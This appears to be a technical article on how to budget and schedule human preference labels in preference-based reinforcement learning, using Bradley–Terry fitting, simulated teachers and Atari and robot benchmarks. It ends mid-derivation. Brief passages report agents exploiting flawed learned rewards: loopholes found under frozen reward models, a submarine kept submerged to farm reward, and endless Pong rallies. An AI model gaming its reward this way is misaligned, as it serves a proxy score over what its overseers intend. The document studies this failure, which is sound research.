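# Scheduling human preference queries in preference-based reinforcement learning

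## How preference queries fit into the training loop

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from comparisons instead of scores. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that scores each action, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect the highest total. This works well when the task has an obvious score, as many video games do, but badly for tasks like driving considerately in traffic or helping around a house, where people recognise good behaviour but cannot write the formula for it. In preference-based methods, a person sees two pieces of behaviour and chooses the better one. The system fits a reward function to these choices and trains the agent on that function.

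Two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced its modern form, which uses deep neural networks for both the agent and the reward. Many people now call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, a broader term that also covers ratings, corrections and written comments.

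People answer preference queries slowly, and their time costs money, so someone has to decide how many questions to ask, when to ask them, and what to ask about. Those decisions depend on where the questions come in the training process.

### Once round the loop

One test task in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) is to drive a simulated robot car to a marked goal. The car's policy, its rule for choosing actions, takes in the current state (position, heading, distance to the goal) and outputs an action (steer, accelerate). The policy is random at first, so the car wanders. The program stores each run as a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions.

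Next the program draws pairs from the store. It can pair whole trajectories or segments cut from them, which are short clips that often last a second or two. Each pair becomes a query. A person watches both clips and picks the better one, and that answer is the label. Many interfaces also accept "equally good" and "cannot compare"; the program keeps ties and discards pairs that the person could not compare.

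Researchers call whoever answers the queries the oracle, even when many of the answers are wrong. Often the oracle is a program, called a simulated teacher, that answers instantly and for free using a reward the agent cannot see. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduces simulated teachers with human failings, such as one that gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning and another that gives the wrong answer one time in ten.

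The program uses the new labels to refit the reward model, which estimates how good each action is, so that it gives higher totals to the behaviour people preferred. Reinforcement learning then resumes with the reward model's output in place of the missing reward, and the policy shifts towards whatever the model scores highly. The car drives differently, the program adds its new trajectories to the store, and the loop repeats.

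In practice, these stages overlap. The car can keep driving while a person works through a backlog of queries. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to methods like this, in which the agent can keep running without waiting for feedback or needing a human constantly present. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function also changes during training. Each time the reward model is refit, the policy's objective changes and the scores on old trajectories become out of date. PEBBLE, one of the two algorithms that Lee and colleagues use as baselines, rescores all stored trajectories after each refit, which takes computing time but no new labels.

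The timing of queries matters because the current policy limits what behaviour there is to compare, and the labels shape the next policy. In the first round, a query may compare two cars that both wander aimlessly, while in the last round it may compare two that both reach the goal, one a little more directly. Each query takes the person a few seconds, but the reward model learns very different things from them.

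### From an answer to a reward

To fit a reward model to comparisons, the program needs an assumption about how rewards produce answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward model's score for action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(\sigma)$ for the sum of those scores over a segment $\sigma$. The model puts the probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 at

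$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)} + e^{R(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2))}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first segment a total of 2 and the second a total of 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the predicted probability that the person picks the first segment is $7.39 / 10.11$, or about 73%.

Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the absolute level of the reward, a limit that *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) states formally. This is harmless when all trajectories have the same length, but it can matter when the agent can end a run early. Adding a positive constant to every step's reward favors longer runs, and comparisons between clips of equal length cannot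 detect that constant.

The scale of the reward does matter, because it determines how consistent the teacher is. Lee and colleagues vary it in their simulated teachers by multiplying both totals by a rationality constant $\beta$. The teacher in the example chooses at random when $\beta = 0$, picks the better segment 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and about 95% of the time when $\beta = 3$, and always picks it in the limit of infinite $\beta$.

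Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the labels look as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum \big[\, y \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + (1-y) \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1) \,\big],$$

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs and $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first segment, 0 for the second and ½ for a tie. In the example, a choice of the first segment adds $-\ln 0.731 \approx 0.31$ to the loss, and a choice of the second adds $-\ln 0.269 \approx 1.31$.

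The slope of the loss determines how far each answer moves the model. If the person picks the first segment, the slope for each total has size 0.269, the probability the model had given to the opposite answer. One full step raises the first total from 2 to 2.27 and lowers the second from 1 to 0.73, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment rises from 73% to 82%. If the person picks the second segment, the slope has size 0.731, and a full step in the other direction lowers that probability to 39%. A surprising answer therefore moves the model much further than an expected one, and an answer the model had predicted with 99% confidence hardly moves it. A real reward model adjusts many shared weights instead of two separate totals, so one label also changes the scores of similar segments.

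The label applies to the sum of the step scores in a segment, so the correction falls equally on every step's score, whichever moment the person disliked. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) describes the difficulty as learning from one bit per episode with no direct information about individual steps. The reward model can separate good steps from bad ones only if they appear alongside different steps across many comparisons.

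Bradley–Terry is an assumption about people, and others are possible. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, allow any smooth, steadily rising curve from reward difference to probability, including Bradley–Terry's. Bewley and Lecue use psychologist L. L. Thurstone's older model, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal distribution. When the two reward totals differ by 1, Bradley–Terry predicts 73%, while Thurstone's model predicts 84% if the difference has a standard deviation of 1. Bewley and Lecue say the two models often behave similarly in practice.

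### Environment steps and labels

A training run uses environment steps and human labels, both of which cost money. An environment step is one action and its consequence. In a simulator, a step takes a little computing time; on a physical robot, it causes wear and requires supervision and occasional repairs. A label takes a person's attention. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, count the two separately, as trajectory pairs and labels, because an agent needs trajectories but no human answers to learn how its environment responds to its actions.

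Using fewer labels often means using more steps, and vice versa. To reduce the number of labels, an engineer can let the car explore before anyone is queried, so that the first queries show varied behaviour instead of the same aimless wandering. The engineer can also generate many more trajectories than anyone will label and show people only the most informative pairs. Both methods use extra steps. To reduce the number of steps, the engineer can ask more questions about stored trajectories, and ask them sooner, so that the policy does not train for long on a wrong reward, but this requires extra labels.

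Whether to put more effort into each comparison or collect more comparisons depends on which resource is scarcer. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) addresses a related problem, where each comparison includes the best of $N$ candidates. It recommends a larger $N$, with more effort per comparison, when human labels are the limiting factor, and a smaller $N$ with more comparisons when a program can easily supply labels.

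Some methods also need fewer labels because of earlier work that the label count leaves out. *UBP2* (2026), which presents a method that starts from nothing, lists earlier approaches that began with a reward model trained on similar tasks, a stock of recorded behaviour, or human demonstrations. Starting with these may well reduce the number of labels needed later, but someone had to produce them. The person answering questions also loses time waiting for the agent to collect data if each new question requires fresh trajectories from a newly trained policy, as Zhan and colleagues point out.

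### Regret and suboptimality

There are two standard ways to measure how well a run went, and they can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Let $V(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under the true reward, and $V^\star$ the value of the best policy. Suboptimality looks only at the policy $\hat\pi$ that comes out at the end: it is $V^\star - V(\hat\pi)$. Regret adds up the shortfall over the whole course of learning. In the version that Wu and Sun use, the agent runs two policies in each of $T$ iterations, one for each trajectory of a possible pair, and

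$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( 2V^\star - V(\pi_t^0) - V(\pi_t^1) \big).$$

In a hypothetical example, the best policy earns 10 per trajectory and two agents each produce 200 trajectories. Regret is the sum of each trajectory's shortfall from 10, while suboptimality is the shortfall of the final policy. The first agent averages 4 over its first 100 trajectories and 9 over the next 100, and finishes with a policy worth 9. Its regret is 600 + 100 = 700 and its suboptimality is 1. The second agent averages 2 while exploring for 150 trajectories, then earns 9.9 on each of the last 50. Its regret is higher, at 1,200 + 5 = 1,205, but its suboptimality is only 0.1.

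Regret is the right measure when behaviour during training has real consequences, as when a delivery robot learns on public pavements and inconveniences pedestrians with every bad run. If the agent trains in a simulator and only the finished policy is deployed, suboptimality is the right measure, because simulated crashes harm no one.

Neither measure includes the labels. Wu and Sun count those separately, adding one each time the agent requests a label. For their algorithm, a tighter bound on regret comes with a higher upper bound on the number of queries. They cite a 2023 result by Sekhari and colleagues, proved for a simpler special case, to show that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off in the worst case.

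Both measures also require the true reward, which nobody has when the oracle is a person. Simulated teachers are appealing in large part because the true reward is known. Lee and colleagues use it to report normalised returns, which divide the average return of the preference-trained agent by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. A good fit to the labels can't replace such measures, because the reward model is trained to compare trajectories but is used to train a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can lead to suboptimal policies.

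### What a query schedule has to settle

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from a statistician's point of view, treats label collection as a sequential design problem in which the goal is to choose each comparison so that the estimated reward becomes as accurate as a limited budget allows. In practice, an engineer has to make five decisions.

1. How many labels to allow in total.
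2. When to ask: before policy training starts or while it goes on, and at an even rate or with more questions early or late.
3. How many queries to send out at once. A large batch lets several people work in parallel, but the program picks the last query in it without knowing the answer to the first.
4. Which pairs to show. The program can draw them at random or look for pairs whose answer would teach the reward model most. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this a separate step: it collects a batch of trajectory pairs first and then queries only the most informative ones.
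5. When to stop, which may be before the budget runs out.

In one set-up with a robot car, Bewley and Lecue gathered 200 trajectories and requested labels after every 10, which makes 20 rounds. Their budgets of 600 to 620 labels each took about an hour of human time. With 600 labels, a round averages 30 labels at about 6 seconds each, or about three minutes of a person's time.

In an hour, the person can label only about 3% of the pairs available by the end of the run. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) notes that $N$ trajectories allow at most $N(N-1)/2$ pairwise labels, so 200 trajectories allow 19,900, which would take 33 hours to label. The pool is much smaller early in the run. After the first round there are 10 trajectories and only 45 possible pairs, so 30 labels would cover two thirds of them. By the last round, the same number of labels has to be chosen from all 19,900 pairs.

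Six hundred answers are too few to rank all 200 trajectories. There are about $2^{1245}$ possible orderings, and 600 answers of "left" or "right" can distinguish at most $2^{600}$ of them, however well the program chooses its questions and however reliable the person is. The reward model therefore has to learn from the labelled pairs that getting closer to the goal is good, and generalise that to trajectories nobody compared. Letting the car drive twice as long would raise the pool to 79,800 pairs without taking any more of the person's time. Whether that is worth the extra driving depends on how well the selection rule can identify useful pairs.

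## Setting the label budget

Budgets in published experiments range from about 150 to 30,000 labels, and no formula gives the right total in advance. An engineer can start from what similar projects used, try several totals with a simulated teacher, and then add labels to allow for the ways people differ from the simulation.

### What the early projects spent

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, and on seven Atari games. In most tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared clips lasting one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per query. The team also ran the tasks with a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward.

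On the robot tasks, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared training on 700 human labels per task with training on 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated ones. With 700 labels the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although its training was less stable. With 1,400 it did slightly better than an agent trained on the true reward. The paper's tentative explanation is that the learned reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes it easier to learn from. The hopping robot also learned to do backflips, for which there was no reward function, from 900 queries in under an hour.

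Atari took far more labels. The team collected 5,500 human labels per game, and the results still varied. In Beamrider and Pong, 3,300 simulated labels were enough to match or nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, the agent came close to that level but learned more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout it never reached that level.

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) varied the label budget in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained a different type of agent on nine games with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. Most of these runs used a simulated teacher. In some runs, the agent also started from demonstrations, recordings of an expert playing the game.

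The table gives scores without demonstrations for the six games that both teams tried, as Ibarz and colleagues report them.

| Game | 2017 agent, 5,500 labels | 2017 agent, 3,300 labels | 2018 agent, 6,800 labels | 2018 agent, 3,400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
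| Q\*bert | 13,000 | 5,000 | 5,800 | 7,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 |

Cutting the labels by 40% did not lower the 2017 agent's scores in Beamrider, Breakout or Pong, but lowered its Seaquest score by a third and its Q\*bert score by more than 60%. Halving the labels lowered the 2018 agent's Breakout score by 60%, yet its scores in Beamrider and Q\*bert went up by about a third. Any one score is weak evidence because it averages only about three runs, and a Breakout score also depends heavily on whether the agent happens to discover how to tunnel behind the wall of bricks.

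The pattern is clearer in the runs with demonstrations. More labels raised the scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Q\*bert and Beamrider. In Enduro, a car race, more labels helped only when the agent had no demonstrations, because the expert had played badly and the demonstrations hindered the agent. Breakout and Seaquest showed no clear trend. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air with any label budget.

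Demonstrations often mattered more than the number of labels. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 labels beat an agent with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, labels alone produced no progress, because an agent exploring at random rarely reaches anything that earns points, which leaves the teacher with nothing to tell apart. Across all nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. An engineer who can get a few demonstrations should probably do so before collecting thousands of extra labels.

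### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

Many recent experiments use Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared budgets of 150, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels on two of these tasks. Its method looks for pairs of clips in which the arm clearly moves, and in different directions, and steers exploration towards situations the teacher has favoured. On the door-locking task, it succeeded almost every time with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Its success rate rose with every increase in the budget, but some other methods did not always improve with more labels. Ni and colleagues suspect that those methods used the extra labels on unhelpful pairs.

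Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, used much larger budgets on the same benchmark. They ran the PEBBLE algorithm with 1,000 to 30,000 labels and recorded, for each task, the smallest budget that gave a success rate above 50%. They then added a small model that compares camera images with a written description of the task. The model labels the easy pairs itself and passes some of the uncertain ones to the teacher. This method matched PEBBLE with about half the teacher's labels on most tasks, and with 80% fewer on the drawer-opening task. When the small model had already learned a related task, 2,500 labels were as effective as 25,000.

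Label budgets on the same benchmark can therefore differ by a factor of a hundred, depending on the task, the algorithm and the level of success the engineer will accept. A total from another project is of little use without these three details.

These recent totals also include answers from programs. Ni and colleagues used a scripted teacher, and Ghosh and colleagues report no labelling by people. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most preference research in robotics uses a known reward instead of people, because people cost too much.

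### How error falls as labels accumulate

Theory gives a rough guide to how much extra labels help. The simplest case is a linear reward model, which describes each action by $d$ numbers, called features, and scores it with a weighted sum of them. For the robot car, the features might include its speed and its distance from the goal. Let $\theta^\star$ be the true weights, $\hat\theta$ the estimated weights, and $x$ the difference between the two segments' feature totals in a query. The true reward difference is $\theta^\star \cdot x$, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into the probability $p$ that the teacher picks the first segment.

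Fitting $\hat\theta$ to $n$ labels is then ordinary logistic regression. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out, the estimate for large $n$ scatters around the truth in a bell curve:

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta-\theta^\star) \to N\big(0,\, I^{-1}\big), \qquad I = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(1-p)\,x x^\top\big].$$

The matrix $I$ measures how much one label reveals about the weights. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at ¼, when the answer could go either way. If we measure the error in units of $I$, then $n(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top I\,(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)$ behaves like the sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables, each of which averages 1. So

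$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top I\,(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)\big] \approx \frac{d}{n}, \qquad \text{typical error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Suppose the car has six features and the budget is 600 labels. The typical error is $\sqrt{6/600} = 0.1$. For evenly matched pairs, where $p(1-p)$ is ¼, this corresponds to an error of about 0.2 in the reward difference, so the model might predict 55% where the truth is 50%. Halving the error takes 2,400 labels, four times as many. Cutting the budget to 150 labels doubles the error, and the model might then predict 60%.

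*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) derives error bounds for this kind of estimate. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) derives a similar bound without assuming a linear reward. It assumes that the true reward is one of $N$ candidates, each with values between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sum of squared errors over all $n$ labelled pairs stays below a fixed multiple of $\ln(N/\delta)$. This limit does not grow with $n$, so the average squared error falls like $1/n$ and its square root like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The term $\ln N$ takes the place of $d$. For example, if each of $d$ weights can take ten values, then $N = 10^d$ and $\ln N \approx 2.3d$.

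The simple rate rests on several assumptions:

- The true reward really is a weighted sum of the chosen features.
- Answers follow Bradley–Terry, and every annotator has the same preferences.
- The labelled pairs differ in every feature. If the car always drives at one speed, no number of labels will reveal what speed is worth.
- The choice of pairs does not depend on earlier answers.
- There are many more labels than features.

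Preference-based training violates most of these assumptions. The policy changes in response to the labels, so later pairs depend on earlier answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this dependence, differences between annotators, and a wrong choice of model among the main obstacles to statistical guarantees.

The formula fits neural reward models even less well, because they have no obvious $d$. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used a network with two layers of 64 units, which has about 5,600 weights if there are 20 inputs. Setting $d$ to 5,600 with 700 labels gives an error of 2.8, which would make the model useless, yet training with 700 labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. Many different settings of the weights produce the same reward, and the training method favours simple ones, so the effective number of features must be far smaller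 than the number of weights, but nobody knows it in advance.

Reward error is also an imperfect guide to performance. The formula describes average error on pairs like those already labelled, but training pushes the agent towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly, including behaviour nobody has labelled. A policy can also be excellent even when the reward model is crude. Cutting the labels to a sixth should multiply the error by about 2.4, but in Pong the agent needed very few simulated labels to play well. The square-root rule is a good reason to doubt that 10% more labels will rescue a failing run, but it can't be used to work out whether the run needs 500 labels or 5,000.

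### Piloting with simulated teachers

An engineer can answer that question for one task and one algorithm by running a pilot. Lee and colleagues built B-Pref for this kind of testing. It has two walking tasks, for a two-legged and a four-legged robot, and two Meta-World tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. It also has six simulated teachers, one perfect and five with a single fault each, so that an engineer can measure the effect of each fault.

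| Teacher | Setting | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $\beta \to \infty$ | Always picks the segment with the higher true reward |
| Noisy | $\beta = 1$ | Picks at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistaken | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Finds the better segment, then gives the opposite answer one time in ten |
| Skipping | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | Gives no answer if both segments earn too little |
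| Undecided | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | Declares a tie if the two totals are close |
| Short-sighted | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

The noisy teacher errs mostly when the two segments have similar true totals. It picks the better segment 99% of the time when the totals differ by 5, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5. The mistaken teacher is as likely to be wrong about an obvious pair as about a close one. The short-sighted teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last 10 steps of a 50-step segment.

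The thresholds for skipping and for ties are each set to a tenth of the current policy's average return over one segment, so they change with the agent's performance. If the policy collects a reward of 400 in a run of 1,000 steps, a 50-step segment averages 20, and the threshold is 2. Without this adjustment, the skipping teacher might skip nearly every query early in training and none later.

Lee and colleagues score the walking tasks by normalised return, where 1 means as good as training on the true reward, and the Meta-World tasks by success rate. They repeat each experiment ten times, discard the best and worst quarters of the results, and average the rest, so that one lucky run does not decide the outcome. To measure the effect of the label budget, they test 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels on the walking tasks, and 10,000 and 20,000 on the Meta-World tasks.

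Wrong answers did much more harm than missing ones. Both tested algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and undecided teachers and often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On the four-legged robot, ties and skipped queries gave better results than the perfect teacher's forced choices. Ni and colleagues also found that making 10% of the labels wrong sharply reduced success on two robot-arm tasks. A budget based on a pilot with only a perfect teacher will therefore tend to be too small.

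In a pilot for the robot car, the engineer might write a rough reward for reaching the goal, train agents with four label budgets, and record their normalised returns. The results in this example are invented.

| Labels | Perfect teacher | Mistaken teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 300 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 600 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 1,200 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

If the target is 0.85, the perfect teacher needs 300 labels and the mistaken one needs 600. With five repeats per cell, the pilot takes 40 training runs and no human time. Doubling the budget at each step suits the square-root rule, since the effects of smaller steps would mostly be hard to distinguish from the noise between runs.

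The target success rate matters as much as the results. Ghosh and colleagues accepted any rate above 50% because they wanted a baseline to improve on, but most customers would not be satisfied with a robot that fails half the time. The stand-in reward should also be about as complicated as what people will be judging. If the aim is considerate driving, a pilot that rewards only reaching the destination will make the task look too easy.

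### From simulated labels to human labels

On most of the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as simulated ones. Dividing a simulated budget by this efficiency gives the number of human labels needed. If a pilot needs 700 simulated labels, people will have to supply between 700 and 1,400. At 4 seconds each, 1,400 labels take about 93 minutes. Over the full range of efficiencies and speeds, the job takes between 35 minutes (700 labels at 3 seconds each) and just under two hours (1,400 labels at 5 seconds each).

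In Atari, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels, so 5,500 human labels were worth about 3,300 simulated ones. At that rate, matching a simulated budget takes about 1.67 times as many human labels.

These ratios are rough because each human result comes from a single run. They also compare people with a perfect teacher, so the conversion should start from the perfect teacher's budget. Starting from the error-prone teacher's budget would count human error twice. For the car, the perfect teacher's 300 simulated labels become up to 600 human ones, matching the error-prone teacher's result in the invented pilot, so that 600 should not be doubled again.

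Simple slips by annotators could explain much of the Atari ratio. Ibarz and colleagues observed that their annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. In the linear model, if a share $\epsilon$ of answers are reversed at random, each label on an evenly matched pair carries $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as much information as it would without slips. Keeping the same accuracy then takes $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many labels, or 1.23 times as many at 5% and 1.56 times at 10%. The penalty is larger for lopsided pairs, where annotators would otherwise almost always answer correctly.

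Extra labels can average out an annotator's random mistakes, but they can't correct for an annotator who wants something other than the task's score. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments on Pong and Breakout, annotators gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, so the reward model sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball for an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. More labels of this kind would only teach the wrong reward more precisely, so clearer instructions would help more.

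Annotators can also improve training when their aims differ from the task's programmed reward. Christiano and colleagues told annotators to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and training on their labels worked clearly better than training on simulated ones. In Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score.

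Fatigue is harder to budget for because neither team measured it. It probably matters little in a 40-minute session and more in a long one. Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 labels an hour, so 6,800 labels would take nine hours. One simple check is to repeat some early queries near the end. If annotators make independent errors 5% of the time, about 9.5% of the repeated answers will disagree, and at 10% about 18% will. With 30 repeats, that means roughly three disagreements versus five, so the check can reveal only a large decline.

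Labellers also work at an uneven pace. Christiano and colleagues attribute the erratic progress of their hopping robot to one contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule. When many labels arrive in a burst, they all cover what the agent was doing at that moment, and other situations get too few labels. A budget of 600 labels therefore needs a matching schedule of working hours.

Some queries produce no label because the annotator cannot compare the clips. If this happens with 15% of queries, collecting 600 usable labels takes 706 queries. Automated annotators can also fail to produce labels. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, as the teacher, and it often gave no preference between clips that looked alike. Each of these failed queries used as much computing as a successful one. Their method predicts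 which pairs the model will be able to label and favours those.

Human labels may cost less than engineers expect. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing time of one Atari run. With costs that close, spending weeks of engineering to save a thousand labels would make little sense for a single task. That effort is easier to justify when each label needs a doctor or a pilot.

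### Signs that the budget is too low

The clearest sign that the label budget is too small is a normalised return that is still climbing steeply at the largest budget tried in the pilot. Once real labelling begins, the engineer has no true reward to check against and has to rely on indirect evidence.

An engineer can judge whether more labels would help by keeping some out of the fitting. Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues both held back $1/e$ of their labels (about 37%) to check the reward model. With 600 labels, that leaves 379 for fitting and 221 for checking. If the model predicts the fitted labels much better than the held-back ones, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning what people want. The engineer can also fit the model to half of the 379 labels and then to all of them. If predictions on the held-back labels clearly improve, more labels would probably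 improve them again.

A poor fit does not prove that there are too few labels, though. In Enduro, the agent drove well even though the reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest value the labels allowed. The simulated teacher distinguished clips that differed by a single point. The model missed those differences but learned that crashes are bad, which was enough to train the agent.

A more serious sign is that the predicted reward keeps rising while the behaviour gets worse. Ibarz and colleagues deliberately caused this by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. With human teachers there is no score to plot, so someone has to watch recent clips and compare them with older ones. The frozen models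 had come from runs with all 6,800 labels, so a larger total would not necessarily have prevented the failure. The models lacked labels on the new behaviour, which an engineer who has used the whole label budget cannot collect.

Before raising the total, it is worth running a pilot with double the budget to check that more labels would help. If the results don't change, the cause may be exploration, as in Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations, or a flaw in the set-up. In Seaquest, for example, Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the end of each game with a small penalty. The agent kept its submarine under water because it gained more reward by using the extra time to keep shooting than it lost to the penalty.

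## Asking before training or during it

An engineer with 600 labels for the robot car can schedule them in three ways. A person can label all 600 pairs before policy training begins, while the car still drives at random. The person can instead answer 30 queries after every 10 trajectories, so that the queries reflect how the car currently drives. Or the car can explore for the first 100 trajectories without any reward from people, to produce varied driving. The person then answers all 600 queries in an hour, and the policy trains on the result.

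Asking throughout training is the hardest plan to organise. Someone has to be available for all 20 rounds, and, as *PAWS* (2026) points out, the engineer must keep updating the reward model as answers arrive. Labels collected in advance don't need this coordination, and many people can supply them at once, as often happens with text comparisons for language models. However, these labels are collected before anyone has seen what the trained policy will do.

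### Training on early labels only

Christiano and colleagues changed one part of their method at a time, and in one version used only labels collected at the beginning of training. A simulated teacher supplied 700 labels per robot task and 5,000 per Atari game, compared with 700 and 5,500 in the full method. This version did so poorly that they concluded feedback generally has to continue during reinforcement learning. The slightly smaller number of Atari labels can hardly be the cause, at least in Pong, where 3,300 labels spread over training worked as well as 5,500.

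The reward model learns from clips of an unskilled policy, but training soon takes the policy into situations that no labelled clip shows. The model's scores are unreliable there, and training pushes the policy towards situations that the model scores too high. If people keep labelling clips during training, they see the new behaviour and their answers correct the model. Otherwise, the error remains and the policy keeps exploiting it.

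In Pong, a player scores by knocking the ball past the other's paddle. The agent trained on early labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A likely reason is that an untrained player misses most balls and almost never scores. The early clips would then differ mainly in whether the agent missed, so they could teach the reward model that missing is bad but not that scoring is good.

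The full method also started with some labels on an untrained policy's behaviour. These made up a quarter of the robot labels (175 out of 700) and 500 of the Atari labels. In Atari, the team fitted the reward model to those 500 before reinforcement learning began, to reduce the risk that the policy would get permanently stuck in bad behaviour. The remaining labels arrived during training, at a falling rate. The program kept only the latest 3,000 Atari labels, so that new ones would have enough influence. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it had dropped the oldest 2,500.

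This experiment shows that early labels on a beginner's behaviour are a poor basis for training, but not whether more varied early clips would work better. Ibarz and colleagues' results with frozen reward models suggest that the clips would have to be very varied, since new agents exploited even models that had learned from a full training run.

### Exploring first with REGIME

Zhan and colleagues designed an algorithm, REGIME, that deliberately produces the variety before anyone answers a query. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the car's speed and its closeness to the goal. Here $\phi(\pi)$ denotes the feature totals that policy $\pi$ collects on average in one trajectory. The algorithm works as follows.

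1. **Learn how the environment responds.** The agent acts without any reward until it has a model of the environment that can predict $\phi(\pi)$ accurately for every policy under consideration.
2. **Choose pairs of policies.** A matrix $\Sigma$, which starts as a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix, records which feature differences the chosen pairs already cover. The algorithm finds the two policies whose difference $x = \phi(\pi^0) - \phi(\pi^1)$ has the largest value of $\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}$, adds $xx^\top$ to $\Sigma$, and repeats this $N$ times. All of this happens inside the learned model.
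3. **Collect trajectories.** Each chosen policy runs once in the real environment, which gives $N$ pairs of trajectories.
4. **Ask.** People label all $N$ pairs, in parallel if they like.
5. **Fit the reward.** The algorithm finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that make the labels most probable.
6. **Plan.** It returns the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest predicted reward. The engineer can also use any other efficient reinforcement learning method for this step.

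For example, suppose $\lambda = 1$ and there are only two candidate pairs. The policies in one pair differ by 3 in speed alone, and those in the other differ by 2 in closeness alone. The squared scores are initially 9 and 4, so the algorithm picks the speed pair. This raises the speed entry of $\Sigma$ from 1 to 10, which lowers that pair's score to 9/10. The closeness pair still scores 4, so it comes next, and its score falls to 4/5. The algorithm then returns to the speed pair and continues to divide its comparisons between the two features.

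A short calculation shows why this protects the final policy. Since $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the estimated weights, its shortfall under the true weights $\theta^\star$ is at most

$$(\theta^\star - \hat\theta)\cdot\big(\phi(\pi^\star)-\phi(\hat\pi)\big) \;\le\; \|\theta^\star-\hat\theta\|_{\Sigma}\;\|\phi(\pi^\star)-\phi(\hat\pi)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

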